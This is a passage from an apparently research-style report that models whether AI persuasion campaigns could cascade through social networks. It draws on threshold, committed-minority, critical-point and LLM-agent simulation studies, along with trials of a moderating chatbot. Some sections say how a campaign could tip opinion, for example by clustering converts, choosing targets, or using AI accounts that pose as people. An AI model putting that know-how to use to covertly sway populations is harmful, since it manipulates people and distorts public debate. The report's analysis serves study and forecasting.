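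Errors of that size would also tip the population in the table without any campaign, because they have much the same effect as a wider spread of thresholds. This is a reason to doubt that a large population that has held the same view for years is just short of tipping. A campaign might still tip such a population by changing the thresholds, for instance by making an action seem less risky.

### Why both sparse and dense networks block cascades

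People in Granovetter's basic model can see the whole crowd. In the model of Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, they see only their own contacts, and adopt a behaviour once a share φ of those contacts has adopted it. Someone with $k$ contacts is "vulnerable" if a single convert is enough, which requires φ to be no more than $1/k$. A single convert can start a cascade across a large random network only if

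$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_k k(k-1)\,\rho_k\, p_k > 1$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people with $k$ contacts, $\rho_k$ is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and $z$ is the average number of contacts. The left side plays the same role as $R$. It is the average number of new links a change can spread along after it travels along one link, counting zero if the person it reaches isn't vulnerable.

With φ = 0.18 for everyone, only people with five or fewer contacts are vulnerable.

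| Average contacts | Left side of the condition | Can one convert start a large cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

The condition holds when people have between just over 1 and about 5.8 contacts on average. In sparser networks, a change soon runs out of links to spread along. In denser ones, most people have so many contacts that a single convert is too small a share of them to change their minds. Extra contacts can therefore stop this kind of contagion, although they help a simple contagion spread.

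Near the upper limit, most pushes fail, but a very rare one reaches almost everyone. In one set of Watts's simulations, a push spread that far once in 1,000 trials, so a long record of failed pushes would not prove that such a network was safe.

Facebook users in the 2010 turnout trial had about ten close friends each, which is outside this range. But Watts's condition applies to cascades that start with one person or very few, and an AI campaign could convert many people at once. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that with enough initial converts, large cascades occur regardless of the threshold.

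### Needing several converted contacts

In a complex contagion, people change only after several of their contacts have. Suppose everyone on a large random network has ten contacts and changes once $m$ of them have. If a share $s$ of people, chosen at random, converts first, the chance $q$ that a given contact ends up converted satisfies

$$q = s + (1-s)\,P(\text{at least } m \text{ of 9 others have converted})$$

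where each of the nine has converted with probability $q$. The tenth contact doesn't count, because that is the person the contact might influence. Above a critical value of $s$, the only solution is for nearly everyone to convert.

| Converted contacts needed, out of ten | Share who must convert first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 22% |

The 1% in the running example would tip the population if people needed two converted contacts to change their minds, but not if they needed three. An analyst who doesn't know which threshold is right can't say whether the campaign would change 1% of people or nearly all of them. The model also assumes that nobody changes back, which is more realistic for buying a product than for holding an opinion.

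Where the converts are matters as much as how many there are. A simple example is a ring of 1,000 people, each in contact with the two nearest people on either side. A person converts once two of these four contacts have. Two converts standing next to each other eventually convert the whole ring, because the people beside them are in contact with both and convert, then the people beside those do, and so on. But 200 converts spaced evenly, one in every five people, convert nobody, because everyone else is in contact with only one convert. If ten converts are placed at random, the chance that two are close enough to start the spread is about 30%.

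Groups of mutual friends can supply the repeated contact that people need. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that threshold cascades occur more easily on clustered networks, in which a person's friends tend to know each other. In an example from Granovetter, someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. If 15 of the rioters and 5 of the others are the person's friends, and friends count double, the person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

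### What kind of converts private conversations make

A campaign that texts voters individually and gets replies from about 1% of them probably produces scattered converts. If a random 1% of people change their minds and everyone has ten contacts, only about 0.4% of people have two or more converts among their contacts. A campaign could do better by concentrating on one workplace, congregation or group chat, where converts would know each other. An assistant that spreads by recommendation among friends might produce clusters of converts without anyone planning it.

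Conversations with a chatbot are also private. If only one convert in three mentions their new belief, the share of people who hear from at least two converts falls about ninefold, to 0.05%. This silence could also favour one side. In experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, arguments against a theory changed what people were willing to post more clearly than arguments for it did.

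Tailoring arguments to each person could make a population easier or harder to tip. If an AI persuades two friends with different arguments, they might reinforce each other's new belief by sharing independent reasons, or each might find the other's reason unconvincing. No experiment described here tested which happens.

Fading makes it harder for converts to accumulate. If two of a person's friends convert a month apart, both count in Watts's model, but most of the first friend's shift may be gone by the time the second converts. A campaign that depends on repeated contact therefore has to reach a group of friends at about the same time.

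### Committed minorities of 10% and 25%

The best-known tipping thresholds are for minorities who never change their minds. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which anyone can talk to anyone. Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both, and a speaker voices one they hold. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop the other one. Otherwise the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority that always says A.

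A listener who holds only B usually has to hear A twice, without hearing B in between, to be won over. This rarely happens when few people say A. With 5% of the population committed to A, the equations settle with about 89% still holding only B and under 1% won over to A alone. Above 9.8%, everybody ends up with A. Below 9.8%, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with population size, so a large country would in practice never reach it.

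In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed each pair the same face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, a committed minority working for the researchers began using a different one.

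Committed minorities of up to 21% failed to get their groups to adopt the new name. On average, only 6% of the other participants were using it by the end, and earlier converts had gone back to the old one. Minorities of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the others, and one of 31% converted everyone. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

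The gap between 10% and 25% probably reflects how easily people switch. In the model by Xie and colleagues, a person can switch after hearing the new opinion twice. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of their participants' choices by assuming that people picked the name most likely to match their partner's, based on about their last 12 encounters. Under that assumption, people adopt a new name only after it becomes common in the encounters they remember, and shorter memories lower the tipping point. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for related models where people differ in how committed they are.

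It would be hard to reach these numbers through AI conversations. If a conversation converts 21% of the people who have it, converting 10% of an electorate requires talking to nearly half of it, and even talking to every voter would convert fewer than 25%. The converts also aren't committed, since most of the effect disappears within months. AI-run accounts posing as people would come closer to the models' assumption of commitment, because they can repeat one position indefinitely. Researchers have tested such accounts mainly in simulated populations.

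### Conventions, crowds and political opinions

Participants in Centola's experiment had no reason to prefer one name for a face over another, except that they lost money whenever they failed to match the other person. Joining a riot also becomes safer as more people join. But someone who disagrees with most people about immigration doesn't lose money in each conversation, and usually has reasons for the view that don't depend on how many others share it. Voters can also choose friends who agree with them, while Centola's participants met everyone in their group, and in politics both sides have committed supporters.

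All of this makes tipping less likely for political opinions than for conventions. Centola and colleagues note that emotional attachment to an established behaviour adds resistance to change, although in their model a bias towards the old convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to tip the population. But that result assumes that people gain by matching each other.

Some political behaviour is closer to a convention. Voters may avoid a candidate they like because they expect others to do the same, and people may keep quiet about an opinion until enough others voice it. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* points out that a social norm may not reflect what people currently think. If most people already hold a view privately, a small campaign could tip what they say in public without changing anyone's private view.

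Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), in *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, model opinions and actions separately. People want to match their contacts' actions, with weight λ, and to agree with their contacts' opinions, with weight β. They also dislike acting against their own opinion. A persuader can change opinions directly, but it spreads the new action only if the people it persuades start acting differently. When everyone mixes with everyone, this requires λ to be below 2 and

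$$\beta > \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.7, β must be above about 0.54. At β = 0.5, persuading the whole population would move opinion from −1 to −0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, but nobody would act differently.

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.9, persuasion does work. On a contact network of 84 people in a village in Malawi, Raineri and colleagues found that tipping everyone required either a committed minority of 23% or persuading 25% of people. Those figures depend on choosing the right people: picking the best-connected by standard measures required at least 35.7%, and if everyone mixed equally, the critical share would be about 41%. The model also assumes that the targeted people hear the persuader constantly and ignore their friends' opinions, which is much more than a conversation or two achieves.

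Raineri and colleagues needed fewer targets when some people had many more contacts than others, whereas Watts found that this unevenness makes cascades less likely. The results are compatible because Watts's cascades start with a random person, while Raineri and colleagues choose whom to target. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a persuader can choose who responds.

### Close to a critical point

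A population can also amplify a push because people respond strongly to the general mood. Let $x$ be the average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, and suppose it settles where

$$x = \tanh(\beta x + h)$$

Here $h$ is a constant outside push and β is now the strength of people's response to average opinion. This is the response function in Michaud and Jansson's model of tailoring, and physicists use the same equation for magnets. For small $x$ and $h$,

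$$x \approx \beta x + h \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx \frac{h}{1-\beta}$$

The total effect of a very small push is therefore 2 times its direct effect at β = 0.5, 10 times at β = 0.9 and 100 times at β = 0.99. The amplification is weaker for larger pushes because tanh flattens. A push of 0.01 on this scale is half a point out of 100, the same as the initial direct total in the running example.

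| β | Amplification of a very small push | Final shift from a constant half-point push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.0 points |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 4.8 points |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 13.7 points |

The campaign has to keep pushing to get these results. Once it stops, a small shift halves in one round at β = 0.5, in about seven at β = 0.9, and in 69 at β = 0.99.

None of these populations tips, because opinion eventually returns to neutral. Above β = 1, opinion has two stable states. At β = 1.2, they are at about 17 and 83 out of 100. If opinion starts at 17, a constant push of 2.5 points raises it only to 25, and it falls back when the push ends. A constant push of 3 points raises it to 87, and it then settles at 83 after the push ends.

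The forecast is very sensitive to β. If β is estimated at 0.9, give or take 0.09, the amplification could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 times. The follow-up surveys in AI experiments can't narrow that range, because participants went back to a public whose opinion had not moved, and in this model they would drift back whatever the value of β. A better test is a news event that shifts everybody at once. If polls return to their earlier level within weeks, the population is probably not close to a critical point. If they take years, it may be, although a lasting change in circumstances could also keep polls from returning sooner.

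### A checklist

Past cases of sudden change can't provide these measurements. According to VoxEU, researchers can't use such observational data to identify which models can predict tipping, so they have turned to experiments. An analyst who forecasts a cascade should name the mechanism and show that its condition is met.

| Condition that favours a cascade | Measurement that would show it | What is known |
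|---|---|---|
| Each convert wins over more than one other | Assign AI conversations at random and survey participants' friends | Not measured for opinions |
| Enough people are ready to follow at every level of support | Show people different levels of support among their contacts and record who changes | Shown for a naming convention, not for political opinions |
| Converts share contacts | Compare the list of converts with a map of who knows whom | Texting individual voters probably scatters them |
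| Converts reveal their new view | Ask friends what they think the person believes | On conspiracy theories, clearer for debunking than for promotion |
| A large enough minority won't change back | Expose converts to counterarguments and count who holds firm | The critical share is 9.8% in one model and about 25% in the naming experiment |
| Opinion is near a critical point | Track how fast polls recover from an event that affects everyone | No estimate in the studies described here |

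Other conditions can damp a push even where one of these holds.

| Condition that damps a push | Measurement that would show it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The effect fades before others respond | Repeat the survey over several months | Usually more than half is gone after a month |
| People are attached to their earlier views | Compare effects on familiar and unfamiliar issues | Effects were smaller for American presidential candidates than for policy issues |
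| Opponents persuade too | Measure the effect on people who hear both sides | The large experiments did not measure it |
| Changed opinions don't change behaviour | Compare survey answers with votes, posts or donations | One AI conversation raised charity donations; evidence on votes is lacking |

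## Testing the update rule on people and on simulated people

In most of these models, the outcome of a campaign depends on how people respond to opinions far from their own. Researchers can test this directly by recording a person's opinion, showing them someone else's, asking again, and plotting the change against the original distance between the two opinions. Positive values mean the person moved towards the other opinion, and negative values mean they moved away.

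### Three predicted curves

Averaging predicts a straight line, because people always close the same fraction of the gap. Bounded confidence predicts the same line up to the distance ε and no movement beyond it. Under repulsion, people move towards nearby opinions and away from distant ones. Sabin-Miller and Abrams (2020), in *When Pull Turns to Shove*, use the formula

$$R = (p-b)\left[1 - \frac{(p-b)^2}{d^2}\right]$$

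where $p$ is the position of the message, $b$ is the person's belief and $d$ is the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion. The table gives the movement in points on a 100-point scale if people close a fifth of the gap under averaging, ε is 30, $d$ is 50, and the repulsion formula has the same factor of a fifth in front.

| Distance to the message | Averaging | Bounded confidence | Repulsion |
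|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 0 | −5.3 |

An AI system that argues for 100 to someone at 40 would therefore move them 12 points closer, not move them, or push them 5 points away, depending on the rule. With repulsion, a persuader can also drive some people to the opposite extreme. In one of Sabin-Miller and Abrams's examples, opinions run from −1 to 1, everyone hears a constant message at 0.25, and $d$ is 1. People who start above −0.75 gather at 0.25, while those below it drift to −1. In their full model, $d$ is 1.3 for messages from a person's own party and 0.8 for messages from the other party, but these values are assumptions, not measurements.

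### What people did when they saw a distant opinion

*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) ran this test on 89 students in the Netherlands. The students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's answer on one issue and answered again. They repeated this several times with new people and issues, for 617 exchanges in total. The students learned nothing else about the other person and heard no arguments, so the experiment isolated the effect of distance.

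Participants moved further towards the other opinion when it was further from their own. The fitted equation gives an average movement of about 2 points at a distance of 20, 8 at 40 and 13 at 60, close to the averaging column in the table. Takács and colleagues also checked whether the line bends downwards at long distances and found no reliable bend, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out some weakening.

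Some students did move away, mostly when the two opinions were already very close. At a distance of zero, any change counts as moving away, so ordinary wavering between two answers produces this pattern.

Wavering can also make the line look steeper than it is. Unusually extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones, and they are also further from most other opinions. If people's two answers would have a correlation of 0.8 without any influence, and the other opinions are unrelated to theirs but equally spread out, this effect alone would produce a slope of about 0.1, compared with the roughly 0.34 that the researchers found. The effect could also hide a little repulsion. A control group would show how large the effect is.

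In a second experiment, Takács and colleagues varied how much participants liked the other person, and found no evidence that people move away from someone they dislike. They also explain why some older experiments seemed to show repulsion. Participants in those studies saw opponents' opinions together with more extreme opinions from their own group, so they may have been moving towards their own side.

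### The Twitter experiment

Modelers who assume repulsion often cite *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group money to follow a bot for a month. The bot posted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and media organizations on the other side. Sabin-Miller and Abrams, who use the data to motivate their formula, report a sample of 1,256 people. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

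This is good evidence that a stream of messages from political opponents can backfire. It is weaker evidence for a repulsion distance, because the messages came from opponents as well as expressing opposing views. If distance alone repelled people, Democrats should have clearly moved away too, unless the conservative messages were much closer to their views than the liberal messages were to Republicans' views.

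Other studies have not consistently found the same effect. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports that such backfiring was rare. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the other side reduced hostility towards the opposing party, though hostility is a different outcome from policy opinions. An analyst could reasonably include repulsion as an alternative case for openly partisan sources, but the evidence does not justify making it the default.

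### An average that describes few people

Individuals may not follow a straight line even where the average does. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, studied this with an online game in which 257 players looked for a hidden dot over 3,760 games. Players first saw a blue circle, which stood for their own opinion and had an 80% chance of containing the dot. They then saw a red circle, which stood for someone else's opinion, and a traffic light showing whether that circle had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being reliable. Finally, they drew their own circle.

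The game tested the Martins model, in which people treat another opinion as evidence that may be worthless. If both people are equally sure of their opinions, which are a distance $D$ apart, the listener moves by

$$\frac{p^* D}{2}, \qquad p^* = \frac{p\,\phi(D)}{p\,\phi(D) + 1 - p}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the source is reliable, before the listener considers what it says, and $\phi(D)$ measures how likely a reliable source would be to be that far away. The listener therefore trusts a source less when it says something surprising. On a scale from 0 to 1, with $p = 0.8$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each person's uncertainty, the listener moves 0.08 towards an opinion 0.2 away, 0.03 towards one 0.4 away and only 0.005 towards one 0.5 away. This works like a confidence bound, except that influence fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance.

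When the circles overlapped and the red one was at least 50% reliable, on average players moved about as far as the model predicted, but the model explained only about 14% of the variation between games. When the circles were far apart, the model predicted that players would ignore the red one. Some did, but others adopted it completely or drew their circle somewhere in between. In these games, players moved an average of 23% of the way to the red circle, but the median was only 6%. An averaging rule with a weight of 0.23 would match the average but describe few players.

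There was little sign of repulsion at a distance. Players moved more than 50 pixels (a tenth of the playing area's height) away from the red circle in 17 of the 1,794 games in which the circles were far apart, and in 51 of the 1,966 games in which they overlapped. Adams and colleagues suggest that players took a nearby but unreliable red circle as a sign that the dot was somewhere else. But hunting for a dot involves no party loyalty, so the game can't show how people respond to political opponents.

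### What online networks reveal about the confidence bound

An analyst who wants a value for ε might look at whom people interact with online. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (April 2026) studied replies on a Reddit politics forum, replies to Italian tweets about COVID vaccines, and follower links among Twitter users discussing contentious American issues. They estimated each user's opinion from the user's posts or the news sites the user linked to, then measured the range of opinions among the people that user followed or replied to.

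If someone at 0.30 follows accounts between 0.20 and 0.45, their range is 0.25. The researchers compared the real ranges with those in networks where each user had the same number of contacts, chosen at random. The real ranges were narrower in all three datasets, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. The ranges were also often lopsided. In the reply networks, people with extreme views interacted more with people nearer the local mainstream than with people even more extreme than themselves.

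Luan and colleagues did not measure whether anybody changed their mind, so these ranges are not estimates of ε in the update rule. People who reply to a distant opinion may be attacking it, and somebody who never encounters an opinion at 0.8 might find one persuasive if they saw it. An earlier study of the same Reddit data followed opinions over time, and Luan and colleagues say it found only limited support for the bounded-confidence update.

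It is therefore safest to use these data only to decide who is linked to whom. An analyst who links similar people in the network and also estimates ε from the same data counts the same tendency twice.

This distinction matters for AI persuasion because a chatbot can present a distant opinion to someone who would never have followed an account that held it. In the large policy experiments, the AI argued for full agreement, so people who initially disagreed started more than half the scale away from that position. A model with any fixed bound below 0.5 predicts that none of them would have moved, yet they moved 15.2 points. If they started at 25 on average, they closed about a fifth of the gap to full agreement, which is close to the weight of 0.188 that fits people in general.

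A modeler could keep the bound by assuming that each fact the AI offers counts as a small step, even when the AI's conclusion is far from a person's current view. But then the bound no longer limits which positions the AI can argue for, and an AI arguing for a more distant position can still influence people. The average could also hide people who ignored the AI entirely, as many players ignored the red circle. The evidence therefore favours letting the AI influence people however far their views are from its position, with some chance that each person doesn't respond, and applying a fixed bound only between people, if at all.

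### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on people are slow and rarely cover a whole network, so researchers increasingly simulate populations in which a language model plays each person. The agents read one another's messages and revise their opinions in words, which the researchers convert into numbers. The researchers don't have to choose an update rule because the language model's behavior determines it, but that rule may differ from how people update their beliefs.

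*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this rule in eight small open models, using 45 claims that were true, false or unsettled. Each model received a conversation in which it had already stated its confidence in a claim, then saw another agent's confidence and answered again. Repeating this with different starting points and wordings gave 73,080 measurements. When the two confidence levels were at least 0.3 apart, between 5% and 24% of answers moved away from the other agent's, depending on the model. Some of this movement probably isn't repulsion, because the models also changed their answers when no other agent had said anything.

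Even a small drift of this kind can dominate a simulation's results. If the average belief rises by 0.02 a round for no good reason, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds. Five rounds of that drift add 0.10, which is more than the 0.094 effect that an average AI conversation about policy has on a person.

Dhayalkar found this in simulations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. With the two models that drifted most, populations that started at averages of 0.3 and 0.7 ended at the same average. Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. In smaller groups of 12 real language-model agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

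*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift in groups of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which talked for 80 rounds. Groups discussing Bitcoin tended to end up against it even when most agents had started in favour, and groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour. DeGroot averaging correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

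Both studies found that the network had little influence on where opinions ended up. DeGroot averaging can produce the same result. If starting opinions are unrelated to who knows whom, it gives roughly the same final average on any large connected network in which no small group has most of the influence. The stronger evidence against averaging models is the failure of their prediction that the final average depends on the starting one.

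The network did affect how quickly agents agreed. In theory, disagreement halves in about

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of trust weights, a number that is closer to 1 when opinions mix slowly. At 0.5 the halving time is one round, and at 0.9 it is about 6.6. Yazici and colleagues' agents followed this formula closely.

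Network shape can matter more when like-minded agents are linked. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Agents using a small Llama model moved towards agreeing with the statement when they often met agents who disagreed with them, and stayed more divided when they met only agents who shared their view. Agents using a small Gemma model hardly changed their opinions on any network until the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, after which the network affected their opinions too.

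### Measuring the bias, and a missing tipping point

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's belief from its language. The software stores each belief as a probability. One language model turns the speaker's belief into a comment, another reads the comment and scores which side it supports, and a fixed formula updates each listener's belief. Because the software records every step, the researchers can compare what the speaker believed with what the listener understood.

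They tested this on 20 agents discussing an invented policy. When the agents were easy to persuade, they should have reached agreement near their starting average of 0.50. The agents did so with GPT-5.4, but ended at 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small errors in expressing and reading opinions had added up in one direction. Without the stored beliefs, a researcher might have reported that the population had turned against the policy.

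Akbar and colleagues also added a minority that never changed its mind and raised its share from 5% to 40%. The majority's average belief rose smoothly, with no tipping point. But they point out that their formula cannot produce one. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the majority starts at 0.2 and gives half the weight to that starting view and half to the average opinion of the whole population. If a share $c$ always says 1, the majority settles at

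$$b = \frac{0.1 + 0.5c}{0.5 + 0.5c}$$

This is 0.24 when $c$ is 5%, 0.33 at 20% and 0.43 at 40%. No value of $c$ produces a jump, so the result is not evidence for or against tipping in human populations. A committed minority can tip a population only if the update rule allows it, as the rules in the naming experiment and the model by Xie and colleagues do.

*SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that unconstrained agents agree too quickly on controversial topics, so it also adds an explicit update formula. The formula makes the simulation easier to control, but the simulation can no longer test how opinions change, because the modeler has already written that into the formula.

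### A study in which persuaders did move the agents

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) seems to contradict the finding that agents end up at the position their model prefers. It reports 4,400 simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents, using two GPT and two Gemini models. One or two agents argued for a fixed position for ten rounds, and the researchers measured every other agent's belief after each round. With one persuader, average beliefs generally moved away from the model's preference and towards the persuader's position.

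The main difference is that the August simulations included a persuader that pushed steadily in one direction. Yazici and colleagues' simulations had none, so nothing opposed the model's bias. When the August researchers added a second persuader on the opposite side, beliefs ended much closer to the position the model was biased toward. This fits the earlier results, since opposing persuaders partly cancel each other out, leaving the model's bias to determine the outcome. The August simulations were also shorter, which gave drift less time to build up, and the software kept reminding agents of their current beliefs.

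Fewer agents also moved noticeably towards a single persuader in the densest network (22% to 52%) than in the sparser ones (69% to 83%). However, only one of the five networks was dense, and the researchers set agents' starting beliefs according to their position in the network. The difference could therefore come from those starting beliefs or from some other feature of that network, rather than its density.

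Most of the influence the paper measured was direct. In runs with two persuaders, seeing the opposing persuader's own posts was associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 over ten rounds. Seeing other agents pass on that persuader's position was associated with a shift of 0.015 to 0.053. This suggests some spillover, but far too little for a multiplier well above 1. With one persuader, agents who saw more posts did not consistently move further, so it is unclear how much of their movement came from the posts. These results are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign which posts each agent saw.

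### Uses and checks

Simulations with language models are most informative when the population being studied consists of AI agents, such as a team working on a shared task. For human populations, they are better at suggesting what to measure than at forecasting how large an effect will be. In the August simulations, for example, agents' beliefs often changed, but the agents announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages. Researchers could test whether people announce reversals as rarely. If they do, monitoring posts would miss much of a campaign's effect. Simulations can also provide realistic messages for experiments on people.

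A forecast from simulated people should be compared with a run that has no persuader. If average belief rises from 0.50 to 0.70 with a persuader and from 0.50 to 0.65 without one, the persuader added 0.05, a quarter of the apparent effect. The runs should start from several different averages, because it is hard to measure a persuader's effect on a population that drifts to 0.95 without one. All 4,400 of the August simulations included a persuader. The researchers measured each model's preference outside the network, but that doesn't show how far the agents would have drifted while talking to one another without a persuader.

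Shuffling the network tests whether a result depends on who knows whom. The analyst keeps each agent's number of contacts but randomly changes who those contacts are. If the result stays the same, the original pattern of contacts did not cause it. The comparison should include the spread of opinions and the speed of change, because the average opinion can stay the same even when the network matters.

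The forecast should also hold when the language model or the wording changes. From the same starting average, Akbar and colleagues' four models produced final averages ranging from 0.01 to 0.50. In Dhayalkar's simulations with a mid-sized Qwen model, making the agents' messages assertive instead of neutral lowered the final average from 0.76 to 0.48.

The most important test is to compare the agents with people, which neither the August study nor Akbar and colleagues did. A researcher could give agents the same task as Takács and colleagues' students, then compare the average movement at each distance and the shares who don't move or who move away. The agents' opinions should also fade over simulated weeks as people's do. Matching single exchanges isn't enough. In Dhayalkar's tests, DeGroot averaging predicted agents' next answers reasonably well, but with one model it predicted that a group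 would come to believe a false claim more strongly when the agents actually came to reject it. Validating a forecast for a human population therefore also requires data on how opinions changed by AI spread between people, and those data are still missing.

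## Comparing the predictions with evidence on polarization

An analyst can check the models' overall predictions against real populations even without data on how people pass on opinions that AI has changed. Polarization is an obvious outcome to check because surveys track it.

| Model | Average opinion | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader with a common goal, under averaging | Moves towards the persuader's position | Narrows if the persuader reaches both sides |
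| Rival persuaders | Moves little if they are equally strong | Narrows if the same people hear both, widens if each keeps its own audience |
| Tailoring to the position | Stays near the middle or slides to one side | Narrows slowly if people respond weakly, can widen into two camps if they respond strongly |
| Bounded confidence with a constant source | Moves towards the source as far as it wins people over | Narrows if people stay within reach, widens if some drop out of reach |
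| Threshold contagion | Barely moves below a critical size, then jumps | Widens as converts accumulate, then narrows as holdouts disappear |

Only the averaging model with a single persuader predicts whether the spread of beliefs will grow or shrink, and only if the persuader reaches both sides. Every other model can predict either more or less polarization. For a yes-or-no belief that spreads by threshold contagion, for example, the standard deviation is 0.10 when 1% of people hold the belief, 0.50 when half do, and 0.10 again when 99% do. Researchers therefore can't tell which model is right from a rise or fall in polarization unless they also know what the persuader did and whom it reached.

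### Two trials of a chatbot that argued for the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested a chatbot meant to move people toward the centre of an opinion scale. In the first trial, in December 2024, 811 American adults rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose 4. About half of the participants then had a conversation of up to six minutes with GPT-4o, which was given their answer and argued for 4. The others discussed Ukraine with a chatbot that was not meant to change their minds.

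The average distance from 4 fell by 0.39 points more in the first group. Walter calls this a reduction of about 20 percentage points, which seems to mean a fifth of the starting distance. A fifth is close to the weight of 0.188 that fits the large policy experiments. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and the midpoint between them barely changed, from 3.77 to 3.74. Averaging predicts this pattern for a persuader at the centre.

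In the group with the persuasive chatbot, 62% gave the same answer afterwards, and 33% moved closer to the centre, compared with 9% in the control group. The 0.39-point effect therefore came from roughly a quarter of participants moving about a point and a half each. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again under a different researcher's name, so they would not connect the two surveys. The effect was still statistically significant.

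In the control group, Walter told its chatbot to make people feel validated and more confident in their views, so the trial compared an AI meant to moderate opinions with one meant to reinforce them. If the reinforcement worked, 0.39 overstates the effect of moderation. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group rose only from 1.80 to 1.84, which suggests that the overstatement is small. But people selected for answers away from the centre tend to give more central ones when asked again. The validation may have cancelled some of that shift, in which case the overstatement is larger than the small rise suggests.

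The control group is also a rough test of tailoring to a person's position, and six minutes of agreement did not noticeably drive the two sides apart. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found no strengthening of attitudes. But Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that AI-written messages reinforced people's existing beliefs in studies by Robb Willer. He thinks the use of such messages could increase polarization.

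Walter's second trial, in August 2025, was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. It compared three ways of delivering the same arguments for a position in the middle of the scale.

| Method | People | Change in distance from the centre | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 287 | −0.14 | 0.016 |
| Conversation with a person from the other side | 283 | −0.10 | 0.143 |
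| Written list of arguments | 277 | −0.24 | below 0.001 |

The human persuaders were offered a $1 bonus for succeeding. The differences between the three methods could easily be due to chance. This trial had no untreated group, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. The evidence that AI reduced polarization therefore comes mainly from the first trial.

The human persuaders also moved 0.12 points closer to the centre, about as far as the people they were trying to persuade. The pairwise rule from Deffuant and colleagues assumes that both people move in this way. A chatbot that starts every conversation from the same position doesn't move, so replacing human conversations with AI ones removes half of the change that the rule predicts.

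### Disagreement and dislike

Political scientists distinguish issue polarization, which is how far apart people's opinions are, from affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other side. The models in the table describe only opinions. A study that measures dislike can show that a technology has an effect, but it can't test the models' predictions without an assumption about how dislike depends on disagreement.

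Walter measured both. In the first trial, the moderating chatbot had no clear effect on warmth towards opponents or on the belief that opponents shared participants' moral values, though participants said they understood opponents better. In the second trial, agreement that opponents share one's moral values rose by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale after the AI conversation. Reported understanding fell under all three methods, though the fall after AI conversations could be due to chance. Participants could also give part of a dollar to someone on the other side, and they gave 20 to 25 cents on average whichever method they had experienced. But the trial could reliably detect only differences between methods of more than about 7 cents.

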